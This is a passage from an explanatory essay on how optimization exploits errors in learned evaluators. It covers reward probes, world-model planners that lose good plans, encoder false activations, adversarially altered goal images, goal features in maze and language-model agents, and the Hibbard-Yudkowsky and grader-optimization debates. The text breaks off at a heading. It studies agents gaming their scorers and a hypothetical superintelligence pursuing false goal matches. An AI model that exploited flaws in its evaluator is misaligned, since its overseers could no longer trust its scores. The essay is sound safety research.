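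The trained policy averaged 63.4 factual claims per answer when no corrections were inserted, compared with 63.6 for the original, so the reduction did not come from making fewer claims. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by no more than a point, and the tenth fell by two. Prasad and colleagues put the computing cost of the rewards for the first 300 training steps at about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search.

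Using the probes to choose among 256 responses also succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than using Gemma's own written ratings. The features evidently contained information about quality that was missing from those ratings.

### What freezing prevents

If the reward probes read the policy's own features during training, the policy could raise its reward either by writing better corrections or by changing those features so that the probes gave the same bad correction a higher reward. In the earlier notation, training would change φ as well as the output.

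Prasad and colleagues block the second route by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. This copy processes the policy's text, so its features depend on that text but not on the policy's new weights. Changing how the policy represents a claim internally therefore cannot raise the reward unless it also changes what the policy writes.

Freezing the encoder φ keeps its set of false activations from changing, but reinforcement learning can still search that set. The policy can learn to write text that produces the features the probe rewards without resolving the error, such as a false correction worded like the accurate ones in the probe's training data. The probe may also score a falsehood highly if the original model represents it as true.

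Some evidence suggests that optimization did not seriously reduce the reward probes' accuracy. Gemini's assessments showed that the corrections improved over 360 training steps. The probes also selected responses about as well using the trained policy's features as using the frozen model's, although this comparison used only one training run. However, Gemini provided both the probe labels and the final assessments, so a consistent error in its judgments could have raised both the reward and the measured improvement. Prasad and colleagues checked for this by auditing labels and outputs by hand.

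They conclude that, in this experiment, learning the intended behavior was easier for the policy than evading the probe. They add that further optimization could plausibly change this and that the safeguard needs more testing.

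## Planning toward a goal in a learned feature space

Unlike a reward model, which scores outputs that a policy has already produced, a planner has to predict outcomes before it can score them. Robotics researchers often use a latent world model for this, which combines an encoder φ with a predictor f. The predictor estimates the features of the next image from an action and the features of the current image.

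### How the planner works

The user gives the goal as a picture, such as a photograph of the room with the diamond in it. A typical planner then works as follows:

1. Encode the current image as z₁ and the goal image as z_goal.
2. Draw a few hundred action sequences at random.
3. For each sequence, apply the predictor one action at a time, ẑ₂ = f(z₁, a₁), ẑ₃ = f(ẑ₂, a₂) and so on, to get the predicted final features ẑ.
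4. Give the sequence a cost of ‖ẑ − z_goal‖², the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of features.
5. Keep the sequences with the lowest cost and draw the next batch from a distribution fitted to them.
6. Repeat from step 3, and finally return the mean of the last distribution as the plan.

This is the cross-entropy method, or CEM. The planners discussed below usually draw 300 sequences, keep 30 and run for up to 30 iterations. A related method, MPPI, averages the sequences, giving more weight to those with a lower cost. Gradient-based planners adjust a single sequence along the gradient of the cost instead of sampling many. With any of these methods, the agent can carry out part of the plan, take a new image and plan again, which is called replanning.

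The goal feature is the negative of the distance to z_goal, so one picture and the encoder define success without a separately trained goal detector.

### Three distances

Three different distances can describe how close a plan comes to its goal:

- The predicted distance is between the predicted final features and the goal's features.
- The achieved distance is between the goal's features and those of the image that the camera records after the plan has run.
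- The physical distance is between the state the agent reaches and the goal state, for example in centimeters.

The planner minimizes only the predicted distance, which an error in the predictor can make small when the achieved distance is large. The plan then fails, but the next camera image shows the failure, and replanning may correct it. An error in the encoder can make the achieved distance small when the physical distance is large. Only this error produces a false activation from a real scene, and the next image then seems to confirm that the plan succeeded.

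Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *PhyLatent*, give an example of each error. They studied LeWorldModel (LeWM), which reduces an image to 192 features, on a task where a robot arm moves a cube. For two failed attempts, they reset the simulator and ran an alternative plan from the planner's search.

| Error | Plan | Predicted cost | Cost of achieved features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Original | 2.87 | 227.16 | Failed |
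| Predictor | Alternative | 55.00 | 81.32 | Succeeded |
| Encoder | Original | – | 207.37 | Cube 10.00 cm from goal, failed |
| Encoder | Alternative | – | 345.24 | Cube 1.49 cm from goal, succeeded |

In the first attempt, the predictor ranked the plans wrongly, but the encoder ranked their actual outcomes correctly. In the second, the encoder ranked the failure above the success.

Even the second case is not a clear false activation. LeWM's training pushes its 192 features toward a standard normal distribution, so two unrelated images should have a squared distance of about 2 × 192 = 384. A cost of 207 therefore indicates a poor match to the goal. The failed outcome ranked higher only because the successful one scored almost as badly as an unrelated image.

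### How a longer search can lose a good plan

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measures how often predictor errors mislead a planner. Most benchmarks report success with replanning, which can hide bad plans because the agent can recover from them. Tian and colleagues instead ran one search per problem and tested the current plan in the simulator after every iteration.

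The effect was large for DINO-WM, a world model built on the image encoder DINOv2, on Wall, a task where an agent moves between two rooms through a door. With CEM, the success rate on 148 problems peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling during the first 30 iterations. LeWM's success rate fell less, from 0.68 to 0.64 on the cube task and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

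These figures understate the losses, because later iterations also solve some new problems. On Wall, 122 problems had a successful plan at some iteration, and the final plan failed on 64 of them, or 52%. Tian and colleagues calculated this loss rate for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven of them, covering three world models and both CEM and MPPI, lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%.

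The cause is the same as in the best-of-n example, where a larger search was more likely to select a mistake. A sequence can have a low predicted cost because it is good or because the predictor underestimates its cost, and CEM keeps both kinds at each iteration. On Wall, when two candidates differed in predicted cost, about 85% of the difference carried over to their achieved cost at iteration 10, but only 44% did at iteration 20, when CEM was selecting mostly on prediction error. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) also warns that a low predicted cost is not enough evidence that a plan reaches the physical goal.

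Tian and colleagues' "true cost" is the achieved distance, so it also depends on the encoder. Success is measured separately, from the simulator. On Wall, the median true cost rose after iteration 11 as the success rate fell, so the achieved distance generally reflected that plans were getting worse. This suggests that the predictor was the main source of error.

### Why the model's own scores do not reveal bad plans

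One safeguard would be to reject suspicious plans. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for this on problems that an earlier iteration of CEM had solved. A score can be judged by how often it picks out the failed plan from a pair in which one plan fails and the other succeeds. Guessing would be right half the time, and a perfect score would be right every time.

The predicted cost was right 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on the cube task. The distance from the predicted final features to the nearest training example did slightly worse than guessing. The best of several other novelty scores reached 56% and 63%. This is not surprising, because the planner had selected every plan because its predicted outcome looked like success. For nearly all the failed plans, the predicted final features were as close to the training data as those of real images.

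Scores based on the actions did little better, reaching at most 63% on Wall and 56% on the cube task. Limiting actions to the range in the training data reduced the loss rate on Wall from 52% to 37%, but left it at 16% on the cube task. There, only 3% of actions had been out of range, so most bad plans combined ordinary actions in sequences that the predictor got wrong.

### The mislabeled positions

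Much of the problem on Wall came from an error in the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the images but only one unit in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates, so it predicted only half of the real change in position, though its validation loss looked normal. CEM exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large.

Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised CEM's success rate from 0.39 to 0.82 and cut the loss rate from 52% to 5%. In a comparison on 50 problems, fine-tuning on the original labels reached a success rate of 0.42 and fine-tuning on corrected labels reached 0.84, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

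The 52% loss rate is therefore a poor guide to how badly planners do with correctly labeled data. But the labeling error on Wall cannot explain why LeWM lost 16% of its solved problems on the cube task or 47% on Reacher, where a jointed arm must reach a given pose.

### Checking a plan against its own prediction

Tian and colleagues' remedy, the round-trip check, tests whether the planned actions fit the changes the model predicts. A small network h takes two consecutive predicted feature vectors and estimates the action taken between them. If the estimate differs from the planned action, the plan gets a penalty.

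The world models in the study predict one list of features for every five actions. The network can often recover the sum of the five actions, but it cannot recover each one, because moving one unit right in a single step leads to the same place as moving 0.2 units right in each of five steps. On TwoRoom, the network explained 96% of the variation in the sums but did no better on individual actions than guessing their average.

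If Aₜ is the sum of the planned actions in block t, and the plan has H blocks, the mismatch is

r = (1/H) × Σ ‖h(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − Aₜ‖²,

and the planner minimizes

predicted cost + β × (σ_cost / σ_r) × r.

σ_cost and σ_r are the standard deviations of the predicted cost and the mismatch across the current candidates. Their ratio puts the two terms on the same scale, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

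The check can help without identifying every bad plan. Suppose a bad plan has a predicted cost of 2 and a mismatch of 4, while a good plan has a cost of 3 and a mismatch of 1. If the mismatch is added to the cost with a total weight of 0.5, the bad plan's cost becomes 4 and the good plan's becomes 3.5, so the planner chooses the good one.

The table shows how many solved problems each planner lost without the check, and how often its final plan succeeded with and without the check.

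| World model | Task | Planner | Solved problems lost | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 75 of 111 (68%) | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 64 of 122 (52%) | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 64 of 137 (47%) | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 35 of 110 (32%) | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 25 of 151 (17%) | 0.62 | 0.72 |
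| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 25 of 152 (16%) | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 15 of 104 (14%) | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM | PushT | CEM | 15 of 178 (8%) | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 12 of 165 (7%) | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 13 of 185 (7%) | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 3 of 48 (6%) | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 0 of 46 (0%) | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0 of 50 (0%) | 1.00 | 0.92 |

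The check improved all seven planners with high loss rates, five of them significantly. It did not significantly improve the other six, and five of those had a lower success rate with it. Tian and colleagues recommend leaving planners like these six unchanged. Developers can identify them by measuring the loss rate on about 50 separate problems.

On Wall and the cube task, the check also did better than stopping CEM at its best iteration. On Wall, penalizing disagreement among five predictors raised the success rate only to 0.61. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time in the main tests.

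Replanning reduced the benefit of the check on Wall, where the standard procedure stops each search after 10 iterations. The check raised the success rate there only from 0.88 to 0.89, but still raised it from 0.70 to 0.81 on the cube task.

The check is itself a learned score, so a longer search might find plans that exploit its errors too. On Wall, the success rate with the check fell from 0.76 after 30 iterations to 0.65 after 60, although there was no such decline on the cube task. The check also does not protect against encoder errors. If a plan would put a glass replica in the diamond's place, and the predictor forecasts the resulting features correctly, the actions and the prediction agree.

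### Remedies for gradient-based planners

Gradient-based planners are faster than CEM but can be more prone to exploiting the predictor. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured the achieved distance minus the predicted distance on 50 PointMaze problems. This difference grew during gradient-based planning but stayed close to zero for CEM. This fits Tian and colleagues' PointMaze result, in which CEM lost none of the problems it had solved.

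Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of retraining the predictor while keeping the encoder fixed. In one, called online world modeling, they ran the planner's actions in a simulator, encoded the resulting images and added them to the training data, so that the predictor could learn what those actions do.

Adversarial world modeling needs no simulator. It applies adversarial training to the predictor, altering the features and actions in the existing training data. The objective is to minimize

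max ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z_next‖²,

where the maximum is over changes δ_z and δ_a within set limits.

The table shows success rates with replanning, using DINO-WM.

| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, online | Gradient, adversarial | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |

Adversarial training reduced the gap between achieved and predicted distance, but online training did not. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that covering more of the planner's behavior is not enough, and that the cost must also change smoothly with the actions. On PushT, adversarial training made the cost visibly smoother, while online training hardly changed it. Another possible explanation is that the planner found new errors after each round, as happened when Nguyen and colleagues retrained classifiers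 on fooling images.

*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) changes the planner but not the world model. The planner, GRASP, adjusts both the actions and the features at each intermediate step. It penalizes any difference between the features at one step and the model's prediction from the step before. This lets it evaluate all the steps in parallel.

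The planner can go wrong by choosing intermediate features that no real image would produce. Psenka and colleagues found that a tiny adversarial change to the features of a state far from the goal could make the model predict that doing nothing would reach the goal in one step.

GRASP avoids following such gradients by treating the features that enter the predictor as constants when it computes the gradient. The gradient can still change the actions, and a separate term pulls each predicted step toward the goal. On PushT with 40 steps, this raised the success rate from 46.6% to 59.0%.

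Psenka and colleagues prove that if a planning objective stops these gradients, its optimal solutions will include plans that are inconsistent with the model. GRASP therefore periodically returns to ordinary gradient descent through the whole sequence. Without this step, its success rate was 1.6%.

The two papers' results are not directly comparable. Psenka and colleagues count a plan as successful if the learned world model predicts that it reaches the goal. Tian and colleagues' results show how misleading this measure can be. GRASP's results establish that it is better at finding plans the model predicts will succeed, but not that those plans work. The evidence for adversarial world modeling is stronger because Agrawal and colleagues also compared predictions with what happened in the simulator.

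### When the encoder is wrong

To separate encoder errors from predictor errors, Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, ranked the same 300 action sequences twice, once by the predicted features and once by the features actually achieved. They then compared each ranking with the physical results, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement.

For LeWM on Reacher, the correlation rose from 0.46 with predicted features to 0.98 with achieved ones, so nearly all the error came from the predictor. On PushT, it rose from 0.19 to 0.63, so a substantial error remains in the encoder or in how the planner compares features. On the cube task, both correlations were close to zero, and achieved features were equally uninformative for four other types of world model.

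The features may still contain information about the cube despite the cube result. All the sequences came from the end of a CEM search, so their outcomes may have differed little. The cost also depends on everything in the image, including the arm, while the physical measure used only the cube's position.

Encoders can also mislead a planner far from the goal. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) compared features of rendered images directly, without a predictor. The distance between features was often useful near the goal, but farther away it could favor a similar-looking position on the wrong side of a wall. A planner that minimizes this distance may get stuck there, even if the position's features are not close enough to the goal's to count as success.

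*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a more severe failure, in which a LeWM model succeeded in under 1% of trials in scenes where actions changed only a small part of the image. Probes could not recover the positions of the pusher or the objects from the model's features. States that differed only in those positions probably had very similar features, which would make them near collisions.

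In the extreme case, an encoder gives every image the same features, so the features are easy to predict and every state matches the goal. Min and colleagues removed the part of LeWM's training that keeps features spread out, and the features collapsed. The model's prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, but its success rate fell on every task.

In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026), Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues prove that a better predictor, like a better read-out, cannot repair such collisions. In their experiments with deliberately altered images, retraining the predictor barely helped, while retraining the encoder restored most of the lost performance. Zeng and colleagues also improved LeWM by training its features to predict physical quantities such as positions. Together with several other changes, this raised success on the cube task from 69.7% to 81.7%.

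### Altered goal images and the search for a false activation

Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, exploited encoder errors by making a barely visible change to the goal image so that its features resembled those of a scene with the target object in a different place. On PushT, where the agent pushes a block into position, LeWM's success rate fell from 87% to 32%, although the world model and planner were unchanged. Random noise twice as large had no noticeable effect.

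The planner often worked toward the wrong goal rather than failing at random. With a somewhat larger change to the goal image, the block ended up closer to the false position than to the true one in 65% of episodes. A state with the block in the false position has features close to those of the altered goal image, even though a person would see that the block is in the wrong place. Such a state is therefore a false activation, but it exists only because somebody altered the goal image.

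A stronger example would be a planner that, given an unaltered goal image and a working encoder, reaches a state whose features nearly match the goal's without solving the task. None of these studies reports such a case. The closest is the cube that ended 10 cm from its target, but the final state's features were still far from the goal's.

This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare. The simulated tasks contain few objects, and none that could be mistaken for the goal, such as a glass replica or a photograph of it. The encoders also seem more accurate near the goal than far from it. Bhosikar and colleagues found that moving the block in PushT changed the features quickly at first and then less and less, so most badly wrong positions were about equally far from the goal in feature space.

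Also, most of the studies were not designed to find such cases. Tian and colleagues recorded each plan's achieved distance and whether it succeeded, so an easy first step would be to sort the failed plans by distance and inspect those closest to the goal.

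## Whether an agent would seek false activations of its own goal feature

Engineers build reward models and planners' distance measures to score things, but an agent can also develop goal features during training that nobody designed. Whether the agent would seek states that falsely activate these features depends on what the features do inside it, and researchers have begun to examine this directly.

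### The maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that Di Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network has 3.5 million parameters and chooses each move from a picture of the maze. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent walks to it in some mazes, but in others it misgeneralizes its goal and heads for the corner.

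In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese about 71% of the time. Three distances in the maze were enough to predict its choice 82% of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which still helped predict the choice after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. Cheese that looks close seems to attract the agent even when the walls make the route long.

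A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to positions in the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the grids and found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these channels with ones from a different maze to check whether the agent used them. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behavior mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

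The team then set a single activation in one of the channels to +5.5 by hand. The agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the corresponding part of the maze, although there was nothing there.

The agent sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores cheese, and it was hard to steer to squares far from its usual path to the corner. The researchers scored each target square by the average probability of the moves leading straight to it. In 13-by-13 mazes, the mean score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must track its location too.

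Another experiment used the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. This fits better with channels that mark where the cheese is than with an agent that seeks to maximize these activations, which might be expected to go for the cheese more when the signal is stronger. However, the agent may already have been responding as strongly as it could.

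All of these experiments edited activations inside the network, so they do not show that any input has the same effect. A patch of cheese-colored pixels on an empty square might have that effect, and this would be a false activation. The edits suggest what the agent would do if it saw such a picture, but a hand-edited set of activations may not correspond to any picture.

### Goals that extend to similar objects

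Brown and Young's maze agents respond to inputs that resemble their goal. The researchers trained some agents on one goal and 96 others on two goals in sequence. After the second stage, those 96 agents still valued features of the first goal, even when the second goal shared none of them. When the goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the new feature. Training on one feature could also change how much an agent valued another feature that had never earned it a reward.

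A simple model of learning predicted many of these preferences. Let x be the list of an object's features, with 1 for each feature it has and 0 for the rest. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains fully on goal x_g, the model gives another object x′ the value

V(x′) = V(x_g) × (x′ · M x_g) / (x_g · M x_g),

where M is a table of how much training on each feature raises the value of every other.

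Suppose the goal is a red cross. Training on crosses adds 4 to the value of crosses, training on red adds 1 to the value of red, and shape and color contribute independently. A red cross then has a value of 5 and a black cross 4. Suppose also that blue is much more noticeable than red and that the network partly confuses the two, so training on red adds 1.5 to the value of blue. A blue cross then has a value of 5.5, and the agent prefers it to the object it was trained to find. These numbers are invented and are not evidence that such cases are common, but they illustrate how an unfamiliar object could outrank the real goal without anyone searching for a misleading input.

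### Goals in language-model agents

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model gpt-oss-20b navigate grid worlds described in text. They trained small networks to decode a map of the grid from the model's activations. The maps were blurry, but even on the largest grids the estimated position of the goal was on average less than two steps from the true one. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Some of those matches must be chance, since there are only four moves and more than one can be right.

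The agent was also attracted to keys that had no use. In some grids a key opened a door on the way to the goal, and the agent used it correctly every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. When one of two equally short routes to the goal had a key on it, the agent collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, the attraction is closer to a second goal than to a false activation, because nothing suggests that the agent mistook the key for the goal square.

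Reading a goal from a network does not show that the network acts on that goal. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations in a single layer at the positions where their map readers worked, the agent's behavior did not change. It changed only when they edited all the layers at once, at other positions in the text.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) provide stronger causal evidence in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B lists of two to four small programming tasks and found 122 attention heads whose output represented the next task. Attention heads are the components that bring information from earlier text to the current position. Copying the output of these heads from a Python program into an unrelated C++ program made the model write the same operation in C++ up to 96% of the time, counting partial versions. The heads therefore represent the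 operation the model is about to write separately from the code that implements it.

Other experiments suggest that the model frequently rereads the task list, compares it with the code written so far and works on whatever is missing, rather than holding this goal in memory. When the researchers changed what a broader set of 250 heads read from the task list, the model switched to the substituted task about 94% of the time.

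One test came close to a false activation of "this task is done". The model had finished the first of three tasks and would normally have started the second. The researchers replaced the heads' queries, which determine what they look for in the text, with queries from a program in which the first two tasks were finished. The model then skipped the second task and wrote the third in about 57% of cases, compared with about 3% when they used random heads. Like the cheese experiment, this test edited activations rather than the input. A corresponding input might be an empty function named after the second task, if the model treated it as finished.

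None of these features represents how good a situation is. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for features that do. They trained a small network to predict from a language model's activations whether its answer to a problem would be correct, and found that fewer than 1% of the activations in a layer were enough to make the prediction. Setting the most important 1% to zero in a single layer cut the model's accuracy on math problems from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Doing the same to randomly chosen activations had almost no effect. In the one layer where they also tested factual recall, accuracy on that task changed by less than four points.

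Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the numbers they removed may include unusually large activations, whose removal could disrupt the model for other reasons. Even if the numbers represent the chance of success, the experiment does not show that the model chooses its next step to raise them. However, the team also guided a search over solutions with related activations that track whether the latest step improved the odds of success. That search ranks candidates by the model's own features, so a wide enough version could select ones with mistakenly high scores, as best-of-n does with a reward model.

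### The argument in four premises

It is one thing for an agent to have a goal feature and another for it to pursue that feature's errors. An agent will choose a false activation over a real success if all of the following are true:

1. The agent searches over possible plans.
2. It ranks the plans by a learned feature.
3. The search can reach plans that lead to false activations.
4. Those plans outrank every real success that the search finds.

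How many of these hold depends on the type of agent.

| Premise | Reactive policy | Planner with a fixed evaluator | Agent that can reflect on its evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches over plans | No, although training may have | Yes | Yes, and it can decide how widely |
| Ranks plans by a learned feature | Not explicitly | Yes | Partly, since it can discount scores it distrusts |
| Can reach false activations | Only those it happens to encounter | Depends on its actions and the size of the search | The same, but it can avoid places where it expects errors |
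| False activations outrank real successes | Matters only if it encounters both | Likely where real success is hard | Only if it fails to recognize them as errors |

### A reactive policy

A reactive policy maps each observation to an action without comparing plans. The maze network is roughly reactive, since it computes each move in one pass through its layers. It may do some route-finding within that pass, but presumably to find a path to the cheese rather than to find whatever would most activate its cheese channels.

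Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes an extreme version, a machine built from a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy a house reliably, but we shouldn't expect it to discover strange new ways of making the house tidy, because it doesn't search for them. It would respond to a misleading object in its path but wouldn't look for a more effective one. The jewel beetles seem to be similar, since they landed on the bottles they came across.

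However, training is also a search, and its results depend on what it rewards. The maze agent was rewarded only for reaching real cheese, so training never reinforced walking to an empty square. Training against a learned reward model can reinforce false activations, but in the reward model rather than in the agent's own goal feature.

### A planner with a fixed evaluator

A planner that scores predicted outcomes with a learned feature meets the premises about search and ranking by design. Whether it can produce a false activation depends on its abilities. A robot with a workshop and a supply of glass can make a glass diamond, but one that can only push blocks cannot. A weak agent may therefore produce no false activations in any test, even though a stronger agent with the same goal feature could produce them.

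The chance of finding a false activation also depends on the size of the search, as in the best-of-n example. If one plan in 10,000 leads to a false activation, a planner that considers only three random plans has a 0.03% chance of including one. But plans are seldom random. If a planner has learned to propose plans that its evaluator scores highly, and one proposal in 20 now leads to a false activation, three proposals will include at least one such plan about 14% of the time.

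Existing planners give little direct evidence about whether false activations outrank real successes. Some planners with learned world models solve a problem early in their search and then lose the solution as the search continues, but this seems to happen mainly because they mispredict the effects of actions. The strongest reason to expect false activations to rank higher is that they are often much easier to achieve than real successes.

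### An agent that can reflect on its evaluator

A more capable agent might understand that its evaluator makes mistakes and that a wider search will find more of them. Whether it then avoids these false activations depends on what it wants as well as how intelligent it is. In the best-of-n example, going from 1,000 to 10,000 candidates raised the expected score but roughly halved the expected true value. An agent that cares about true value, and knows how common the mistakes are, would stop at around 1,000 candidates. An agent with the same evaluator and knowledge that cares about the score would keep going.

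The agent that stops needs some standard besides the score, or it would have no reason to call a high score a mistake. Its standard may also differ from its designers'. Let A(s) mean that the agent, after thinking it over, would count state s as a success. The set of false activations F then has two parts:

- states that the agent would recognize as mistakes, where A(s) is false;
- states that it would endorse, where A(s) is true although the designers' property P(s) is false.

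Reflection gives the agent a reason to avoid a state only if it would recognize that state as a mistake. A capable agent may still be very good at bringing about false activations that it would endorse. Suppose the agent's idea of a diamond covers any hard, clear, sparkling stone. It would reject a photograph of a diamond taped to its camera, but it might fill the room with cubic zirconia and see nothing wrong.

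### The smiley-face dispute

People argued about these two kinds of error long before anyone could look for goal features in a trained agent. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values.

The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether the recognizer would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling person. If it did, a superintelligent machine with those values might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

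Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that even simple neural networks can learn to distinguish smiley faces from human faces. He argued that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicts itself because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a tiny smiley face from a person.

Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* (2008) that telling two things apart is easy, since any difference between two images is enough. Deciding which side of a category's boundary a new case belongs on is harder, and the training data do not settle it. In his example, the machine learns from three smiles, labeled positive, and eight other pictures, labeled negative, which show frowns, cats, a boat and a car. Later it encounters molecular smiley faces. All eleven labels are consistent with either counting these as smiles or excluding them.

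The number of possible rules makes this worse. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A sorting rule labels each image yes or no, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Any realistic set of labels covers almost none of the images on which these rules differ, so what the network learns depends on its bias toward some rules over others.

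Yudkowsky's answer to the charge of contradiction is sound. An encoder can preserve the difference between a person and a smiley face while the read-out gives both a high score. The machine would then know that the smiley faces are not people, but its goal would not depend on that knowledge. Hibbard assumes that the machine would recognize the smiley faces as mistakes, whereas Yudkowsky points out that it might endorse them.

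But the counting argument does not show that a network would learn the bad rule. If it did, no network could recognize new photographs, since the same argument applies to them. Training strongly favors some rules over others, and the favored rules are often the ones people would choose. In the same essay, Yudkowsky gave training a neural network on winning and losing chess games as an example of a plan too simple to work. A later commenter pointed out that AlphaZero learned to play much that way. AlphaZero had an advantage over a smile detector, though, because the rules of chess determined the true result of every game it trained on.

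Hibbard's plan to hard-wire the recognizer is a weakness. Networks can learn to reject smiley faces if the training data includes them, but a fixed recognizer cannot learn from a mistake that people notice only later. Yudkowsky adds that the mistake could stay hidden for a long time, because a weak machine can produce smiles only by pleasing people and so will seem to work.

Yudkowsky argues that even a perfect smile detector would not be enough, because a powerful machine could surgically fix people's faces into smiles. The detector would be correct to identify these as real human smiles. Its activations would be false only relative to happiness, the goal Hibbard intended the machine to have.

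### The most face-like image

Grace revived the question after networks had become much better at learning complicated categories. Yudkowsky had also argued that human values are fragile, in that leaving out one component, such as boredom, could make the future nearly worthless. Grace replied that human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks wrong. Yet networks that learn faces from data do not leave out the nose, and almost all the faces on a website of computer-generated portraits look normal. Grace suggests that if AI systems learn human values as well as they have learned faces, the remaining differences may be too small to matter.

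Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, was unconvinced: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". His point was that a network may recognize faces and still produce something very unlike a face when used to generate the most face-like image possible.

Commenters answered that face generators draw samples and do not maximize anything when they make a picture. The generator behind such portraits turns a list of random numbers into an image that resembles its training photographs. One commenter set all the random numbers to zero, the center of their distribution, and got an ordinary face.

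That picture shows the generator's version of a typical face. Soares was asking about the image that scores highest on a face detector, and other commenters argued that this is the relevant comparison for a goal. The most typical essay is of little use to a person who wants a very good one and needs some way to recognize it. If a search relies on that person's judgment, the judgment has to be accurate for whatever the search finds, including things unlike any ordinary essay.

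AlexNet classified unrecognizable images with near certainty, which supports Soares's claim about ordinary classifiers. Adversarial training can narrow the gap, but did not close it in the networks that Feather and colleagues tested.

Both sides have a point, because the answer depends on how the agent chooses plans. If it samples plans from a distribution learned from sensible human plans, the quality of faces produced by generative models is encouraging evidence. Its plans should mostly resemble the ones it learned from, though they will not usually be better. If it generates many plans and keeps the one with the highest score, the detector's rare mistakes still matter. Most useful planners will probably combine the two methods, so the risk will depend largely on how strongly they select for high scores.

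### Grader optimization

Alex Turner, who supervised the research on the maze network, argues that the problem comes from a particular agent design, which Turner calls grader optimization. One part of the system proposes plans, another part grades them, and the first part's main or only aim is to get high grades. Such an agent has a reason to look for mistakes in the grader. Turner thinks trying to build a grader without exploitable mistakes is hopeless, and estimates a roughly 95% chance that nobody will train one that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence.

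Turner illustrates the alternative with two imaginary children, each with a mother who wants him to work hard at school. The first mother makes her son care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, so he gains by misleading her. The second makes her son care about working hard. On his way into class, he notices his friends talking about a video game, predicts that he will daydream if he stays, and walks away. He compares and evaluates plans, but he isn't searching for the plan that would get the highest possible rating from him.

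The distinction does not depend on tampering. Even if the grader were a calculation inside the agent that nothing in the world could alter, the agent would still want plans that the calculation overrates. The distinction also does not depend on whether developers use grades in training, since rewarding an agent for touching diamonds may teach it to care about diamonds rather than rewards.

A commenter called tailcalled suggested that the second child might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed that the boy could make this mistake. The boy would be overrating a terrible plan, but he would not have gone looking for a plan to overrate, and he would want to avoid the mistake if he understood it.

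### Objections from Shah and Byrnes

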